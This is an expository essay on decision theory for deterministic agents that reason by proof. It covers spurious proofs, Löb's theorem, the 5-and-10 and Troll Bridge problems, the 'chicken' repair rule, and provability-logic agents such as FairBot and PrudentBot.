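Every state leaves two actions open, so the agent has a decision to make even by Joyce's standard. If the three states are equally likely, ordinary causal decision theory gives A an expected value of about 33 and B and C less than 7 each. But A yields 100 only in the state that rules it out, so anyone who takes A gets nothing, while anyone who takes B or C gets 10. The agent should plainly avoid A, and a theory that didn't count this case as a decision couldn't give that advice.

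Sandgren and Williamson delete the best outcomes of some actions, but they allow that there is a sense in which an agent can perform those actions, such as taking a bet, even though the past and the laws determine that it won't. They claim only that the agent shouldn't count a prize as a reason to take the bet if it could win that prize only by breaking a law.

### Where the arrow leads

A search also has to distinguish being able to send a command from being able to get a particular result. In the ordinary corridor, the designer's choice of supposition hardly matters, because the map contains rooms and charges but not the remote past. Suppose a technician offers the robot Suzie's bets, with winnings and losses in units of charge, and the robot takes Bet 1 with the left command and Bet 2 with the right. The motors respond to either command, so the search can mark both as open. But it still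 has to calculate where the left command leads, and marking that command as open doesn't specify what to hold fixed in the calculation.

If the designer uses McCarthy and Hayes's method of cutting the output line, the search leaves the past as it was. It then labels a gain of 10 units as reachable in the case where P is true, and it ranks the left command above the right whatever probability it gives to P. If she instead has the search delete outcomes that are certain to break a law, the left command leads only to a loss of 1 unit, and the robot goes right. Both programs have the same commands and labels, but the first loses 1 unit every time it plays and the second gains 1.

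## Agents that choose by proving what each action implies

The designer of a search has to decide what the program holds fixed when it works out where an unsent command would lead. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010) describes an agent that seems to avoid this decision. The agent and its world are both deterministic computer programs, and the agent has the full text of both. It looks for mathematical proofs of sentences such as "if I go left, I gain 1 unit", without supposing a small miracle or a different past.

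These sentences use the "if" of elementary logic. The formula p→q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. If the robot goes right, "if I go left, I gain 1 unit" is true, but so is "if I go left, I gain 1,000 units". An agent that trusted every true sentence of this kind could not choose sensibly, so Slepnev's agent uses only the ones it can prove.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

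Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. His world program calls the agent's program once to predict its choice and fill the opaque box, and again to find out what it actually takes. An output of 1 means the opaque box alone, and 2 means both boxes. The agent has two steps:

1. Go through every proof up to a fixed length and collect the theorems of the form "if I return A, the world returns U".
2. Find the theorem with the largest U and return its A.

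The proofs can use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA can prove facts about programs because we can encode a program and the steps of its run as numbers. The agent can easily prove from the text of the world program alone that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and returning 2 yields 1,000, so it returns 1.

McCarthy and Hayes's method would recommend taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does, if we cut only the line that carries the actual choice. In Slepnev's version, "I return 2" is about the agent's program, so it covers the prediction as well as the choice. A reader asked what the proofs add beyond replacing every call to the agent with a constant and running the world. Slepnev admitted that they add little, except that they let the agent also recognise a differently written program that provably gives the same output.

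Since the agent returns 1, the conditional "if the agent returns 2, the world returns a billion" has a false premise and is therefore also true. Suppose PA proved it. PA also proves that returning 2 yields 1,000, and the world can't return both amounts, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't return 2. From that it could prove that returning 2 yields any amount, including more than the agent could get by returning 1. The agent would then return 2, contrary to what PA had proved. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it doesn't prove the conditional, and the conditional doesn't affect the agent's choice.

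The agent can't use this argument to predict its own choice. It would need to know at least that PA is consistent, meaning that PA doesn't prove a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### A valid proof that leads to the worse choice

The agent in Newcomb's problem compares all the theorems it finds. An agent that acts on the first suitable proof can fail at a much easier choice, between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give an example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on. The agent keeps whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "taking 5 yields x, and taking 10 yields y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10.

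We would expect the search to fail, because 10 is more than 5. But let S be the sentence "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0".

| The agent takes | "Taking 5 yields 5" | "Taking 10 yields 0" | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | True, because the agent doesn't take 10 | True |
| 10 | True, because the agent doesn't take 5 | False, because it yields 10 | False |

S is true if and only if the agent takes 5, and a proof of S would make the agent take 5. This seems consistent both with S having a proof and the agent taking 5, and with S having no proof and the agent taking 10. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows which case holds.

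Let □S mean that S is provable in PA. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □S→S, then PA proves S. If S has a proof, a long enough search will find a proof that favours 5, so the agent will take 5, which makes S true. This argument can be formalised in PA from the text of the two programs, so PA proves □S→S. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S, and the agent takes 5.

The theorem is surprising because □S→S seems so weak. Its proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a self-referential sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L→S.

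1. If L is provable, then □L→S is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, PA can also prove that it is, by checking the proof. So □□L holds as well.
3. From □(□L→S) and □□L, principle K gives □S. So □L→□S.
4. We are assuming that PA proves □S→S. Together with step 3, this gives □L→S.
5. But □L→S is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L. It can therefore also prove □L and, by step 4, S.

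The agent makes no logical mistake. *Embedded Agency* points out that it can't correct its choice by thinking for longer, because taking 5 makes S true. People call such a proof "spurious". *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that the result is the same whether the agent finds the proof itself or an adversary supplies it.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), published a version in which the agent is supplied with a proof. UDT is updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses by considering what follows if its program gives a certain output. The agent checks any proof it receives and acts on it if it is valid. A second program supplies the proofs, but it searches only for proofs that the worse action is best and ignores natural proofs that favour the better one. By Löb's theorem it finds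 one, and the agent takes the worse action. So an agent can choose badly even if its source of mathematical advice is always right.

### The order of the search

The agent could instead accept any proof about the two payoffs, searching short proofs first, and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. It would then take 10, since the natural proof is very short. But cousin_it points out that we can put a long calculation into the part of the world program that pays 10. The spurious proof may then be shorter, because only the natural proof has to include that calculation.

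Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when the order matters for a simple agent. For each action, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. He proves that the agent always stores either the true payoff or the first one on its list. If it could prove any false payoff for an action, PA would prove that the agent does not take that action, so every payoff for the action would be provable, including the first.

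In the corridor, going left really yields 1 unit and going right yields 3. The result depends on which payoffs the robot tests first:

| First payoff tested for left | First payoff tested for right | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Goes left and gains 1 |
| 1 | 3 | Goes right and gains 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Goes right and gains 3 |

In the first row, suppose PA proves that the robot won't go right. The robot then stores 0 for right and 1 for left, so it goes left. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if PA proves the robot won't go right, then the robot won't go right. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the robot won't go right.

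In the last row, the robot tests the highest payoff first for both actions. If PA proved that the robot doesn't go right, the robot would store 3 for going right and so would have no reason to avoid it. Benson-Tilsen proves that testing the highest payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

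A more direct repair appears in Slepnev's 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program will stop, and so whether a sentence has a proof. The agent uses one to carry out three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
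2. For each action, find a payoff that PA proves the action would yield. If there isn't one for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". An agent that takes this step resembles the program that does the opposite of any prediction it reads, but the agent searches for proofs itself instead of reading someone else's prediction.

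If PA is sound, the agent never uses the first step. If PA proved that the agent won't take 10, the agent would take 10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take 10. PA does prove that taking 10 yields 10, and if it also proved that taking 10 yields 0, it would follow in PA that the agent won't take 10. So there is no spurious proof that taking 10 yields 0, and the agent takes 10.

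The post originally said that if the agent used the first step, the theory would be inconsistent, but Slepnev corrected this to "unsound" after a reader's comment. A theory can prove something false without contradicting itself, so in general the argument requires the theory to be sound.

### Several options in an exact sense

The repair gives a deterministic agent more than one option in a precise modal sense. If □p means that PA proves p, then ◇p, defined as ¬□¬p, means that PA doesn't refute p. Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) is the modal logic of □ and ◇ read this way. It contains principle K and has Löb's theorem, □(□p→p)→□p, as an axiom. Principle T, □p→p, is not a law of GL. Every instance of T is true if PA is sound, but by Löb's theorem PA proves □p→p only when it also proves p.

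Suppose the corridor robot follows the repair rule and knows the text of its own program and the world's, including both charges. The robot is still deterministic and goes right, but if PA is sound, ◇(the robot goes left) and ◇(the robot goes right) are both true. PA proves that the robot does one or the other, but doesn't prove which. This position seemed to characterise an agent with a real choice, but it was impossible in a functional frame.

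This ◇ also passes the locked-door test. If the left door is open, PA doesn't refute "the robot enters the left room". If it is locked, PA refutes that sentence, because the robot stays out whichever command it sends. PA still doesn't refute "the robot sends the left command", which seems right, since a robot can send the command even if it won't get into the room.

The accessible worlds are mathematical structures that satisfy all of PA's axioms. If PA doesn't refute a sentence, at least one such structure makes it true. Some of these structures contain, besides the ordinary whole numbers, extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and some of the extra numbers encode infinitely long "proofs". In a structure where the robot goes left, one of these counts as a proof that it won't, so the repair rule makes it go left. Although the reason for the left turn is bizarre, the robot still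 gains 1 unit there, because PA proves that going left yields 1 unit.

An incompatibilist is unlikely to accept this as a power to do otherwise, because it depends on how much the chosen theory can prove. If the rule tests the left command first, adding the axiom that PA is consistent gives a stronger theory, which proves that the robot goes right. Going left is then no longer possible (◇) by the standard of that theory, although nothing about the robot has changed.

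The number of options can also depend on an irrelevant detail of the program, such as the order in which it tests actions. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent without a separate repair rule. For each outcome, from best to worst, it checks whether PA proves that one of its actions would lead there, and it takes the first action that passes. In the corridor it goes right. If it tests right before left, PA can prove at once that it goes right, which refutes going left. If it tests left first, PA can't refute going left, for much the same reason as before. Both programs make the best choice, but only the second has two options in the sense of ◇. I therefore doubt that this ◇ captures what we mean by "could", though it is useful for keeping misleading proofs out of a decision.

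### Agents that reason about each other

Provability logic is also useful for agents that read each other's programs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues study the game in which each of two players gains more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They define a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided PA is sound.

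When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as do the two ways the choice between 5 and 10 might have gone. But PA proves that if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both copies cooperate. They reach the better joint outcome because of the same theorem that leads the agent choosing between 5 and 10 to take the smaller bill.

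FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, it may use the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

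Both are modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about how their opponents act against them and against simpler programs. FairBot's rule against an opponent X, for example, is "FairBot cooperates ↔ □(X cooperates)". We can calculate what two modal agents will do from their formulas alone, using Kripke's possible worlds, and two of the paper's authors wrote a program that does this. Unlike an agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, FairBot can cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language.

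### When proofs have a length limit

A real program has no halting oracle, so its first step can look only for refutations up to some length N. If PA is consistent, the program finds none, and each of the robot's actions is possible in the weaker sense that no proof of length N or less refutes it.

But a program with a limit finishes after a certain number of steps, and PA can prove what it does by following the run. PA can therefore prove that the robot goes right, which refutes going left, though the proof has to be longer than N. If ◇ means that there is no refutation of any length, the robot has only one option, and "possible" and "necessary" again coincide for its actions. The oracle prevents this by putting determinism "just out of the formal system's reach", as Slepnev says in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

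Slepnev objects that N is arbitrary and can't be derived from the world program. The first step must also allow somewhat longer proofs than the second, because turning two conflicting payoffs into a refutation takes a few extra lines. A limit on proof length alone doesn't protect an agent from spurious proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that logicians have versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, and Andrew Critch develops one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

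According to *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, Slepnev's program works for payoffs that are whole numbers or fractions but not for real numbers in general, because even the oracle can't always determine which of two real numbers is larger.

### True conditionals that mislead

The repair prevents certain proofs but, as a reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* pointed out, it doesn't explain what makes a conditional about an unchosen action correct. If the agent proves that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 1,000, it will take action 2, and the second conditional will turn out correct. Nothing similar shows that action 1 would have yielded 5.

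The same reader showed how much harm this can do when an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose the world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A bad adviser gives a probability of 99% to "action 1 yields 1" and to "action 2 yields 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are then true, the first because the agent never took action 1. Slepnev replied that such an adviser can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time". We therefore can't detect the bad advice by checking whether the adviser's confident predictions come true.

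Benson-Tilsen is also uneasy about the repair because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. An agent able to rewrite its program might not keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent might take any action it gives probability zero, but in one framework this may only ensure that the action gets an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any positive fraction.

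Demski's Troll Bridge problem shows that misleading conditionals can arise without a proof that the agent won't act. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and nothing by staying where it is. A troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, in which case the agent loses 10. The agent takes whichever action has the higher provable payoff. It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
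2. It must then also have proved that crossing yields something better. The two results together prove that it doesn't cross.
3. By following the agent's program, PA can also prove that it does cross. So PA is inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
4. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

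The agent stays where it is. If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the troll would have let it cross. Adding the repair rule doesn't help, at least if the agent applies it to crossing first, because crossing after a proof that it won't cross would again show that PA is inconsistent. In effect, the agent treats its own crossing as a sign that its reasoning has failed. Its refusal to cross isn't based on evidence about PA, since the same argument would keep it off the bridge however reliable the theory was. One could still defend the refusal as caution, because the agent can't prove that PA is consistent.

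### Judging other programs

An agent may also need to know what another program could have achieved. Soares and Fallenstein show that the proof search can fail badly at this. Suppose a program can output High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and we know that it always outputs Low. We use the proof search to find the program's best action, and the search happens to test Med before High. PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the result is 3. The search therefore recommends Med.

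The repair doesn't help here, because the program we are judging doesn't follow the rule. Slepnev had warned that his method makes sense only of counterfactuals about the agent itself. This is a serious limitation for a theory of "could", because a technician who wants to know what a robot would have gained by going left can't use the method if she can already prove that the robot went right.

Soares and Fallenstein also consider changing the output of the agent's algorithm in a graph, much as Pearl changes a variable. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If we change only the agent's action, and the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. If we change the output of the algorithm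 that both players run, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should cooperate with its copy, though many decision theorists think defecting is rational.

Nobody has explained how to construct these graphs in general. Doing so would require recognizing the same algorithm in different machines, even when one copy is in an unfamiliar programming language. It would also require a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects others. The rule is clear for an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time, but not for one that bases its choice on a rough model of the agent. The proof search can avoid the graph, but it needs a halting oracle and a world in which the relevant payoffs are provable. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

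### Other ways out

An agent can escape the problem of 5 and 10 by not comparing actions. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein considers an agent that acts once it has proved that some action will achieve a fixed goal, such as gaining at least 7. The agent needs only one conditional, whose premise it makes true by acting. But somebody has to choose the goal in advance, and an agent whose goal is only 1 unit of charge might go left. Fallenstein shows that the problem returns if the agent has a default action and looks for something provably better, because it then needs a conditional about the default it won't take.

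We could also have the agent prove what would happen if it were replaced by a program that always gives a certain output. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct results in worlds that respond only to what the agent does. It works because the premise is about a program that does give that output. But he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning, and we can only substitute another program if we already know which parts of the world to replace.

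According to *Embedded Agency*, adding uncertainty often fails to solve the problem, even though no agent can be sure that its hardware will work. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between 5 and 10 can still have the usual problem within that 95%. An agent that knows it almost always goes left may expect to go right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. It would then avoid going right, however good that path is, because it would expect to be damaged if it did.

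The agent could instead take each action occasionally at random and learn from the results. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will do so, and even then the results may be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, so the applicant could learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if the program had a policy of stealing regularly, the interviewer would see this and not offer the job.

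Demski and Garrabrant argue that the right counterfactuals look easy to us because we set up the problem from outside. We write down a world with a gap for the agent and try different agents in it, which already separates the agent from everything else. An agent inside the world, in the words of *Embedded Agency*, "doesn't have a function. She just has an environment, and this environment contains her." Yet people have no trouble taking the $10. Someone certain she'll take it might think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she can still see that taking the $5 would leave her with less money.
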